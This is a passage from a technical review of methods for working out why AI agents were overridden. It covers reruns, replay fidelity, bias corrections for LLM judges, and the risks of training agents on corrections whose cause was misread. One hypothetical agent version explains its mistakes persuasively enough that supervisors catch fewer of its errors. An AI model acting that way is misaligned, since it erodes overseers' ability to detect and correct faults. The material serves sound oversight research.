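*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five changes: drawing the agent's choice again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to another model. Most faults in the duplicate-order example need one of these, and some also need a change to the surrounding software.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
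|---|---|---|
| Model error | Draw the model's choice again several times, then substitute the right choice | The model's exact input |
| Specification fault | Add or correct the relevant words in the instruction | The model, tools and data |
| Harness fault | Build the prompt as the harness should have built it | The instruction and the tool's output |
| Tool failure | Repair the tool or replace its result with the correct one | The database and the harness |
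| Environment defect | Correct the data, permission or setting | The tool and the harness |
| Mistaken supervisor | Remove the override | Everything else |

Repeating the test for model error, with a current list and a clear instruction, can distinguish a persistent tendency from bad luck. If the agent chooses 102 in nine runs out of ten, it will probably do so again. Switching to a stronger model is less useful for finding the cause, because that model might compensate for a fault elsewhere, for example by noticing a heading such as "as of 09:00".

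Putting a current list into the prompt saves the order whether the fault lies in the harness, the tool or the database. To find out which, a developer can restart only the database updates. If the current list now reaches the prompt, the database was at fault. If it doesn't, the developer can check the tool's output, without running the model, to see whether the tool or the harness was at fault.

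The changed history also has to match the state of the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting an error in the history if its effects remain in the environment. For example, if the agent has already cancelled order 102, inserting a current list that shows the order as active would create a situation that could never have occurred, so the rerun should start before the cancellation.

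### Removing the override

To find out whether an override was needed, developers can delete it and let the agent continue in a sandbox, an isolated copy where cancellations don't affect real orders. Waymo similarly simulates drives without the driver's takeover. If the agent cancels 102 in nine runs out of ten, the override was needed. If it chooses 103 every time, the override prevented nothing, though the supervisor may still have been right to check.

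Continuing the run with the override in place is also useful, because a mistaken override can turn success into failure. If the override included a correction, a third set of runs can replace the correction with a neutral message such as "please continue". If the agent still chooses 103, the interruption alone was enough to make it reconsider, and the content of the correction may not have mattered.

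The closest existing experiment is the part of ReplayRCA in which AI models acted as supervisors. Five models monitored 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. In each run, the supervisor could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or cancellation, before the agent took it. Canale and Soulis compared the results with runs in which the agent carried out its original action.

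The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs and raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. Interventions in failing runs were therefore nearly always warranted, but more than half did not rescue the task. The supervisors also intervened in one to eight of the 25 successful runs. Those false alarms did almost no harm because the agent usually finished the task anyway.

The researchers had selected runs with stable outcomes, so ordinary overrides would often give less clear results. If an agent fails in half of its continuations, it might have succeeded without the override, but leaving it alone would have been risky. Whether the override was justified then depends on how bad the failure would have been compared with the interruption.

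### DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay

Several methods use reruns to test or improve a diagnosis. DoVer and REFLECT test a proposed repair, while Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, mainly tests whether the agent's choice at a step affected the outcome.

| Method | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The lead agent's plan, or its instruction to another agent | All steps before the change | 18% to 28% of reruns succeeded on web tasks and 49% on mathematics |
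| REFLECT | Adds a repair message at the suspected step | The recorded conversation up to that step | The most accurate of the methods using the same judge, on four benchmarks |
| Causal Agent Replay | Usually draws the agent's choice at a step again | The agent's actions before that step | Found the planted causes in two artificial models |

DoVer first splits the trace into attempts, starting a new one wherever the lead agent made a new plan, because each attempt may have failed for a different reason. For each attempt, a language model proposes a faulty step and a repair, and the agents continue from the repaired step in three separate runs. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the repair in at least two runs but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model had blamed a web-browsing agent for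 not finding a file that the agent had already opened, so telling it to open the file again did not help.

On web tasks, 29% to 67% of DoVer's tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the repair. In one such test, the browsing agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool to do it. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. An inconclusive test can therefore indicate a missing tool. The success rates are harder to interpret because the main results don't include unchanged reruns from the same steps for comparison.

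*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of each rerun to revise the original diagnosis, and the gains are largest on traces that contain structured tool calls. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the researchers also tried a placebo message and repairs at the wrong step. Those controls make luck a less likely explanation for a successful rerun than in DoVer. But a repair message may help the agent work around a fault elsewhere, so a successful repair doesn't establish which component was faulty.

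Causal Agent Replay needs no proposed repair, but redrawing one step also redraws every step after it. In the kettle refund example, the agent looked up the order at step 1 and misread the delivery date at step 2. Redrawing step 1 would give the agent another chance to read the date correctly, so step 1 would seem to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, which would be step 2. But if the agent sometimes rechecked the date at step 4, the method would choose step 4, even though the decisive error was at step 2.

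Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In one, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45. These add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works, but it is not evidence about real agents.

Redrawing choices also cannot reveal a fault that affects every choice the same way. With the old list and a vague instruction, the agent might choose 102 every time. *Before the Fall* compared the failure rate from later points in a run with the rate from the beginning, using tasks such as refunds and calendar entries. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely, 7 were unstable and 5 were failures from the start. *Before the Fall* attributes these 5 to the agent's limited capability, but a bad instruction or stale database could produce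 the same pattern.

### Whether the copy matches the original

A rerun is good evidence only if the restored state matches the original in every way that matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this at 24 points in simulated tasks whose tools sometimes failed at random. To rule out variation from a language model, they used a program that followed fixed rules.

They restored byte-identical snapshots and compared the resulting runs with the live run. The runs differed in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of them when 20% failed. A random number generator determined which calls failed, and the snapshots did not record the generator's position in its sequence. Restoring that position as well removed every difference. Before this fix, five copies of each snapshot had agreed with one another in all 24 states, so a developer who compared only the copies would have missed the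 problem.

None of these differences changed whether the task succeeded, because the program retried failed calls. Their effect on a real LLM agent is unknown, since it might respond to an unexpected error by changing its plan or by trying again.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded actions from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 runs passed their strictest check under the usual settings, but 68 passed when they reset the random number generator before every step. Most of this gap came from harmless differences in text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When they compared only the database changes and the final verdict, 66 runs passed under the usual settings and 70 passed with the resets.

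Looser checks can miss differences that matter later. In one case, two reconstructions matched on all of Liu and Lu's main checks, but one had reused a single login token while the other had received a new one at each login. After a logout, the same program could add an entry to a playlist in only one of them.

Developers need a restored run that reproduces the original exactly if they want to explain an exact sequence of events, but estimating how much a repair raises the success rate takes many runs that behave like the original on average. Exact reproduction may be impossible with a model on someone else's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to such a model with the same random seed, none of the four repetitions matched, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled.

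### Costs, outside systems and human reactions

A full search for the decisive step takes a lot of computation. The study of 47 coding failures needed about 331 continuations per run. In simulations, its procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. This was partly because in 30 of the runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step responsible for at least half of the loss.

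Testing one suspected cause takes far less computation, perhaps ten continuations, and developers don't always need to finish them. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids full reruns by changing only the context at a decision point, partly because later steps may differ for unrelated reasons. In the duplicate-order case, the next tool call would show whether the agent chose 102 or 103. SIRCA, the method from Jiang and colleagues, avoids reruns altogether, but its answer is an untested prediction. A company could use methods that need little computation for most overrides and save reruns for serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

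Rerunning an agent is harder when it acts on outside systems, because nobody can unsend an email or restore a live website to an earlier state. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. A sandbox can play back recorded responses, but only until the agent makes a request that wasn't recorded. In one small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 model calls in the reruns had departed from the original path.

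Excluding runs that developers cannot reproduce can also bias the results. Under the usual settings, none of the 20 AppWorld failures that involved several apps passed the strictest check, compared with 42 of the other 51. A company that studied only the reproducible failures would learn mostly about simple tasks.

Rerunning the agent also requires assumptions about how people would have acted. Without the first override, the supervisor might have stopped the agent one step later or refused permission for the cancellation. The supervisor's recorded messages also may not fit the rerun. For example, "103, not 102" makes no sense if the agent has already chosen 103.

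Developers can avoid this problem by removing all later human input and asking only what the agent would have done if left alone. This tests whether the agent was about to make a mistake, but not whether the sister would have lost her kettle, because the supervisor might have caught the mistake later. To estimate that, developers need a model of the supervisor, preferably based on how often that person caught similar mistakes before.

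## Estimating how often each cause occurs when labels contain errors

Reruns can test the suspected cause of a few overrides. A company also needs to know what share of its overrides each cause accounts for, so it can decide how much to spend on retraining, clearer instructions or better tools. If it has thousands of overrides, it will usually have a judge label them all, then count the labels. If the judge mistakes cause A for cause B in more overrides than it mistakes B for A, the shares will be wrong, and collecting more overrides won't correct them.

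### How a judge biases the count

Suppose a company has 10,000 overrides, and half of them are due to model errors. The judge recognises 90% of the model errors, which is its sensitivity. It correctly attributes 60% of the other overrides to something else, which is its specificity. A confusion matrix sets the true causes against the judge's labels:

| True cause | Labelled "model error" | Labelled "other cause" | Total |
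|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other cause | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 65% of overrides as model errors, but the true share is 50%. With 10,000 cases, the usual margin of error is about one percentage point. A million cases would shrink it to a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be about 15 points too high.

The size of the bias depends on the true share:

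reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out only if model errors cause 80% of overrides. The judge also understates changes in that share. If retraining cut the true share from 50% to 30%, the reported share would fall only from 65% to 55%.

### Why agreement statistics are not enough

Researchers often describe a judge by its percent agreement with experts, the share of cases in which both choose the same label. Here it is (4,500 + 3,000) / 10,000, or 75%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement expected by chance:

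kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often the experts and the judge use each label, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows the direction of the bias. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 would score the same on both but report 35% instead of 65%.

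Agreement and kappa also change with the mix of causes. If only 10% of overrides were model errors, the original judge's agreement would fall to 63% and its kappa to 0.20, even though the judge would recognise each kind of case as well as before. Tang and colleagues avoided kappa because very uneven categories can lower it even when annotators mostly agree. But percent agreement can be misleadingly high when most labels are rare, as with the US military's long list of accident codes.

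The confusion matrix is more useful because it can be used to correct the estimated share of each cause. But the correction assumes that the experts' labels are correct, and the studies of coding agents and HFACS found that experts often disagree about causes. A corrected share therefore estimates what these experts would have concluded if they had labelled every case.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

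In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges. It solves the equation above for the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.65 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%.

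In practice, the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that experts have labelled. Suppose experts label another 200 overrides, chosen at random, and find 100 model errors. The margin of error then has to cover both samples. Leaving out a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues make, it is:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the reported share, t the corrected share, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge labelled n = 10,000 cases, and the experts found m₁ = 100 model errors and m₀ = 100 other causes. The margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the company should report 50% with an interval from 39% to 61%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels.

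The correction divides by a + b − 1, so it becomes unstable when that number is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance. Dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in the other figures, and dividing by 0.1 multiplies it by ten. Too few expert labels can also make the result meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to study models that recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

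### Correcting the shares of several causes

With more than two causes, the confusion matrix M contains the probability of each label for each true cause. If t lists the true share of each cause and r lists the reported share, then r = Mt, so the corrected shares are t = M⁻¹r.

A judge that reads only the trace has little evidence about the environment, so suppose that it blames the model for three quarters of environment defects:

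| Judge's label | True model error | True specification fault | True environment defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Specification fault | 15% | 60% | 15% |
| Environment defect | 5% | 10% | 10% |

If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the judge reports 64%, 28.5% and 7.5%, and the inverse matrix recovers the true shares exactly. But if, by chance, one override in a hundred is labeled "environment defect" instead of "model error", the judge reports 63%, 28.5% and 8.5%. The corrected shares then become 30%, 30% and 40%, so a one-point change in the labels shifts the estimates for model error and environment defect by 20 points each.

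This happens because the columns for model errors and environment defects are almost the same. If they were identical, the matrix would have no inverse, and no calculation could separate the two causes. A judge that can tell them apart would solve this problem. Suppose that, after reading the system logs, the judge labelled 70% of environment defects correctly and mislabelled 20% as model errors and 10% as specification faults. The same chance variation would then change the estimated share of environment defects by only 1.5 percentage points. This improvement is realistic because the judge that Raj and colleagues tested found ten times as many benchmark defects after they told it to keep searching.

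A large matrix also needs many expert labels. Seven causes require 42 error rates, and experts may see few cases of a rare cause. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 items, six categories and 200 expert labels. The judge put about 312 items in a category that contained 250. The correction lowered the estimate to about 265 but raised the standard error from 2 to 12. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

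Public health researchers have the same problem when they use interviews with relatives to estimate the share of deaths from each cause. *VA-Calibration* (2026) describes software that corrects these shares with a confusion matrix. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) proposes a simpler matrix for small samples. It gives each cause its own accuracy and assumes that when the program assigning causes is wrong, it favours the same answers whatever the true cause was. Seven causes then need 13 numbers instead of 42. This would fit a judge that attributes overrides to the model whenever it is unsure, but not one that specifically confuses tool failures with environment defects.

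### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct approach, which measures how far the judge's share is from the experts' on the same cases and subtracts the difference:

estimate = judge's share of all cases − (judge's share of the expert sample − experts' share of that sample)

Suppose the judge attributes 128 of the 200 sampled overrides (64%) to the model, while the experts attribute 100 (50%) to it. The judge's estimate is 14 percentage points too high, so the company subtracts 14 from the 65% the judge reported for the 10,000 overrides and gets 51%. If there are several causes, the company can repeat this for each one. The corrected percentages add up to 100%, and the method doesn't require inverting a matrix.

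Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also examine a version that gives the judge's labels less weight if they are less informative. Their formulas give these margins for the running example:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
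|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judge labels alone | 65% | ±0.9 |
| 200 expert labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | ±11.4 |
| Prediction-powered | 50% | ±6.7 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 50% | ±5.9 |

The judge is so inaccurate that its 10,000 labels add little to the experts' 200, and using them with the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a worse estimate than using the expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the weighted method would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, about the same as 970 expert labels would give.

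These results depend on experts labelling a random sample of cases. If they label mainly the overrides with the angriest comments, the judge's bias in those cases may differ from its bias in the rest. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) also warn against using the same labelled cases to train the predictor and to correct it, because this makes the intervals too narrow. A team that adjusts its judge's prompt until the judge's labels match the experts' therefore needs new expert-labelled cases for the correction.

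A correction can also go out of date. Suppose the company measured the judge's 15-point bias in March, and by June the true share of model errors has fallen to 30%. The judge's labels now give a share of 55%. Subtracting 15 points gives 40%, which is wrong, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen formula for this reason, but it works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

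Error rates may change when the company changes its model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions using one set of error rates for both. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the corrected estimate from one judge put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Both judges in the study were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered estimates with separate expert labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Before comparing two agents, a company should therefore have experts label some overrides of each.

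Readers need the raw share, the corrected share, the judge's error rates and the number of expert labels they are based on. The interval should also account for how overrides from the same project tend to be similar. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a like problem, similarity between comments on the same scientific paper, by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random and recalculating the result. A company could draw whole projects or customers in the same way.

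### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more judges seems an easy way to reduce errors, but it works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

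effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more similar judges could not make the panel equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a team needs correct labels to know which judge is best.

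Newer models still make many of the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. The panel was still right 93.3% of the time. Shared errors mainly make results look more certain than they are. With a panel of ten weaker judges, counting every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each item once did not.

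These studies did not involve causes of failure, but a panel of four judges also did poorly at identifying those causes in Raj and colleagues' tests. Judges that read the same trace lack the same evidence, so their errors may be at least as correlated as in these studies. Even if their errors were independent, any bias they all share would remain. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the sensitivity and specificity in the running example would still give an estimate of 63%. Money for eight more judges would usually be better spent on expert labels.

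### What to do with "cannot determine"

A judge that may answer "cannot determine" makes fewer wild guesses, but the company then has to decide how to count those cases. The answer matters because they are not a random subset. In Tang and colleagues' data, they were much more common when the agent had written faulty code than overall. The following invented example has a similar pattern:

| What the agent did | Model error | Other cause | Cannot determine | Total |
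|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated rule | 420 | 120 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrote faulty code | 60 | 140 | 200 | 400 |
| All | 480 | 260 | 260 | 1,000 |

Assume that the labels that name a cause are correct. The share of model errors could then be any of these:

| Treatment of the 260 cases | Share of model errors |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 64.9% |
| Spread them in proportion to the overall totals | 64.9% |
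| Spread them in proportion within each row | 58.7% |
| Report bounds | 48.0% to 74.0% |

Dropping the undetermined cases always gives the same share as spreading them by the overall totals, although spreading makes the sample look larger than it is. Both methods assume that the undetermined cases have the same mix of causes as the rest. Spreading them within each row assumes this only among overrides of the same kind, which is more plausible but may still be false. A cause that leaves no evidence in the trace, such as stale data, is more likely than others to end up undetermined. The bounds require no assumption about these cases because they count all 260 first as other causes and then as model errors.

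The company can narrow the bounds by investigating some of the cases more thoroughly. If engineers with access to the project's files examine a random sample of 50 of the 260 cases and find 15 model errors, the estimate becomes (480 + 0.3 × 260) / 1,000, or 55.8%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points.

Some cases will remain undetermined because the information doesn't exist. *From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to assign causes of death to 6,763 interview transcripts, and GPT-4 labeled 1,503 of them "unclassified". The researchers read those transcripts and found nothing useful in them. The most common transcript recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer. Forcing GPT-4 to choose a cause for each one would have added 1,503 guesses to the totals.

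### Auditing runs that nobody overrode

Even perfect labels describe only the failures that people noticed and acted on. Suppose two versions of an agent each complete 1,000 runs with the same faults, and no run has more than one fault. Supervisors catch 80% of version A's model errors but only 40% of version B's, because version B explains its mistakes more persuasively. They catch 40% of specification faults in both versions.

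| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual model errors | 100 | 100 |
| Actual specification faults | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides due to model errors | 80 | 40 |
| Overrides due to specification faults | 40 | 40 |
| Model errors as a share of overrides | 67% | 50% |

People have become worse at noticing the model's mistakes, so overrides fall by a third and model errors account for a smaller share of them. The company might wrongly conclude that the model has improved. Changing the display, hiring more experienced supervisors or no longer asking for approval before each action can distort comparisons between two periods in the same way.

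To correct for this, the company can have experts examine a random sample of runs without an override. If they check a quarter of version B's 920 such runs, they should find about 15 of the 60 missed model errors. Multiplying by four and adding the 40 errors that supervisors caught gives an estimated total of 100 model errors. For version A, the same check should find about 5 of the 20 missed errors, which also gives a total of 100. These estimates are rough, with margins of about 25 errors for version B and 15 for version A, but they would keep the company from mistaking a large drop in supervisors' vigilance for progress.

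Experts should audit runs that the judge did not flag as well as those it did. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitored agents handling real transactions. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch, but the judge had flagged nothing there, so the Rogan-Gladen formula could not recover any. The experts should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, since *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that showing it on the labelling form pulled people towards it.

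The audit can check some kinds of runs more often than others. A shop could check half of the runs that issued refunds and one in twenty of the others, as long as it counts each fault found in a refund run as two and each fault found elsewhere as twenty.

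## Learning from corrections whose cause was misread

Companies count overrides and also train agents on them. Miscounting a cause wastes money on the wrong repair, but training on a correction whose cause was misread changes the agent, which may then apply the wrong lesson with every customer. In training, developers mainly use corrections as demonstrations for the agent to imitate or as evidence of what the person wants. Both methods usually assume that the agent was at fault, as does reinforcement learning that penalises overrides.

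### Corrections as demonstrations

Imitation learning trains an agent to do what an expert did in the same situation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the agent sees only the situations the expert got into. After its first mistake, it reaches unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that an agent with an error rate of ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.5 if the error rate stayed at 1%.

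Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the agent act and ask the expert what to do in each situation the agent reaches. Developers add the answers to the data they already have, retrain the agent and repeat the process:

D ← D ∪ {(s, π\*(s)) for every state s that the agent visited}

Here D is the training data and π\*(s) is the expert's action in state s. The next agent is the one that best reproduces the expert's actions across all of D.

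A later variant is closer to an ordinary override. In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), the agent acts until a person decides to take over, and only the steps under the person's control become training data:

D ← D ∪ {(O(x), π_H(x)) for every state x in which the person had control}

The person's action π_H(x) depends on the full state x, but the agent observes only part of it, O(x). *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested its method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. In simulation, the car learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or behavioural cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road.

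In the second formula, the method assumes that the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) was at fault. The person chooses an action based on x, but the training data pair that action with the agent's input, O(x). This is harmless if O(x) contained enough information to choose correctly. But if a tool had returned a wrong result, the agent learns to take an action that its input doesn't justify.

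*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) points out that standard imitation methods rely on the learner observing what the expert observed. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from drone footage. The drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, but the drone can't see those lights. A system that imitates the drivers can therefore drive badly even if all of them drove perfectly.

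Developers now also use DAgger for LLM agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a stronger model acts as the expert and takes some of the steps in programming tasks. Agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned more this way than from three other common training methods.

### Corrections as evidence about goals

In the other approach, the agent tries to infer what the person wants so that it can apply that knowledge elsewhere. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for robot arms that people correct by pushing. The robot scores each possible movement on features such as how close a coffee mug stays to the table and how upright it is. Weights, θ, represent how much each feature matters, and the robot chooses the movement with the highest weighted score.

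When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the movement the person would have preferred and updates its weights:

new θ = θ + α × [Φ(person's movement) − Φ(robot's movement)]

Φ is the list of feature totals for a movement, and α controls the size of the update. If the person's version keeps the mug closer to the table, the robot gives more weight to closeness to the table. It can then stay close to a second table without another push.

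The formula attributes the whole difference between the two movements to θ and has no term for a faulty sensor or a mistaken person. Losey and colleagues explicitly assume that if a person intervenes, the robot's movement was wrong, and therefore its objective was too.

The researchers do allow for clumsy corrections. Someone who pushes the mug towards the table may tilt it by accident, and under the formula the robot would then learn to prefer tilted mugs. A second version of the method therefore updates only the feature that the person most likely meant to change.

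The decision to intervene is also evidence, though most methods ignore it. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that the timing of a correction helps a robot infer early where the person wants its arm to go, but added little when the robot needed to learn precise limits. They also cite their earlier finding that people sometimes make unnecessary corrections, especially when a robot seems competent. The update rule changes the weights as much for those corrections as for necessary ones.

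### A refund and a faulty lookup tool

A variation on the kettle refund shows what an agent learns when developers misread the cause. The kettle arrived on 3 April, and the customer asks to return it on 20 April, within the shop's 30-day limit for refunds. This time the lookup tool has a bug and returns 4 March as the delivery date. The agent reads that date correctly, calculates that 47 days have passed, and offers store credit. The supervisor, who has the courier's page open, changes this to a refund by hand.

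If the developers assume the agent was at fault, they will store the pair "delivered 4 March, returned 20 April: give a refund". An agent that imitates this pair learns to give refunds for late returns.

HG-DAgger would make the problem worse because it keeps only the corrected steps. Suppose the tool reports a delivery more than 30 days ago for 40 customers, and the date is wrong for 10 of them. The supervisor changes those 10 decisions to refunds and leaves the other 30 unchanged. Apart from the initial demonstrations, every example of a late return in the data then ends in a refund. With DAgger, the supervisor would label all 40 cases, so three quarters of the examples would end in store credit, and the agent would probably keep following the rule.

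Reward inference can go wrong after a single correction. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.2 to paying a refund and −1 to breaking the 30-day rule. Because it has the wrong date, it thinks a refund would break the rule. It therefore scores a refund at 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and store credit at 0, and chooses credit. The supervisor issues a refund instead, which scores one higher than credit on each feature because it pays out money and appears to the agent to break the rule. With α = 0.5, both weights rise by 0.5, to 0.7 and −0.5. A late refund now scores 0.2, so the agent will prefer it to credit.

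If the developers know that the tool was wrong, they can put the correct date into the record before using the correction. The imitation pair becomes "delivered 3 April, returned 20 April: give a refund", which is a sound example. For reward inference, they can rerun the agent with the correct date. A refund now scores 0.2, while store credit scores −1 because it denies the customer a refund she is entitled to. The agent now chooses the refund, as the human did, so the two outcomes have the same features and the update is zero.

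| What the developers blame | Pair for imitation | Change in the weights | What the agent does with the next late return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent (wrong) | 4 March: refund | +0.5 for both | Gives a refund |
| The tool (right) | 3 April: refund | None | Offers store credit |

The opposite mistake also does harm. In the original case, the tool was right and the agent misread the date. If the developers blamed the tool and discarded the correction, the agent would lose the example it needed to learn from.

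Checking whether a correction leads to success would not catch the error here, because the refund was the right outcome and the fault was in the date attached to the supervisor's correction. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) proposes such a check for LLM agents. It argues that DAgger relies too heavily on the expert and requires a judgment on every step, when many steps can be judged only later. In the paper's method, a stronger model corrects the agent and the agent then continues by itself, which helps filter out bad corrections.

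Some agents learn from corrections without any change to the model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent a memory where it wrote one rule after each task, in the form "when this happens, do that". On simulated banking tasks, an agent built on Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often when it received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and 1.6 times as often when it learned only whether it had succeeded. The researchers work for the company that sells the memory system. The corrections were always right, so the results don't show how a misread correction would affect the agent.

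Engineers can find and delete a written rule much more easily than they can undo a change to a model's weights. But the agent in this study had instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule that came from a verified correction. A rule such as "when a return is 47 days late, give a refund" could therefore remain in place despite many later cases that contradict it.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

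A correction can also mislead a robot that has accurate information, if the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. Suppose the robot's only feature is distance to the table, and someone turns its hand to keep a mug upright. The turn also changes the distance to the table slightly, so the robot infers that the person cares about that distance.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot estimate how well its known features explain a correction. The estimate compares the person's actual push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

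fit = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push almost straight down, so u and u\* are similar and the fit is high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways has used far more force than that change required, so they probably wanted something else. For example, the fit is four times as high when the squared forces are 5 and 4 as when they are 5 and 1.

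The robot uses the fit to calculate a number w, between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that a known feature explains the correction. It then shrinks the update accordingly:

new θ = θ − α × w × [Φ(person's movement) − Φ(robot's movement)]

The sign is negative because the weights here represent costs rather than rewards. If w is 1, this is the ordinary update. If w is 0.1, the weights change by a tenth as much, and if w is 0, the robot ignores the correction. To calculate w, the researchers first had to collect pushes already labeled by whether a known feature was the reason for them.

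For this calibration, 12 people each corrected the robot on features such as the mug's angle or its distance from the table. The fit was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature being corrected. Another 12 people then used the robot with both update rules, on two tasks where its model included the relevant feature and two where it did not. When the feature was missing, the shrunken update brought the robot significantly closer to the desired movement. When the feature was included, the two rules did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the shrunken update, but they did not think the robot understood the task any better. This makes sense, because a smaller update keeps the robot from learning something wrong but does not teach it the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification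 when the fit is low.

The method fails when a feature the robot knows happens to explain a correction made for another reason. In a separate test, the researchers asked people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of the movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, so the robot confidently learned to avoid the laptop. A larger set of features makes such coincidences more likely.

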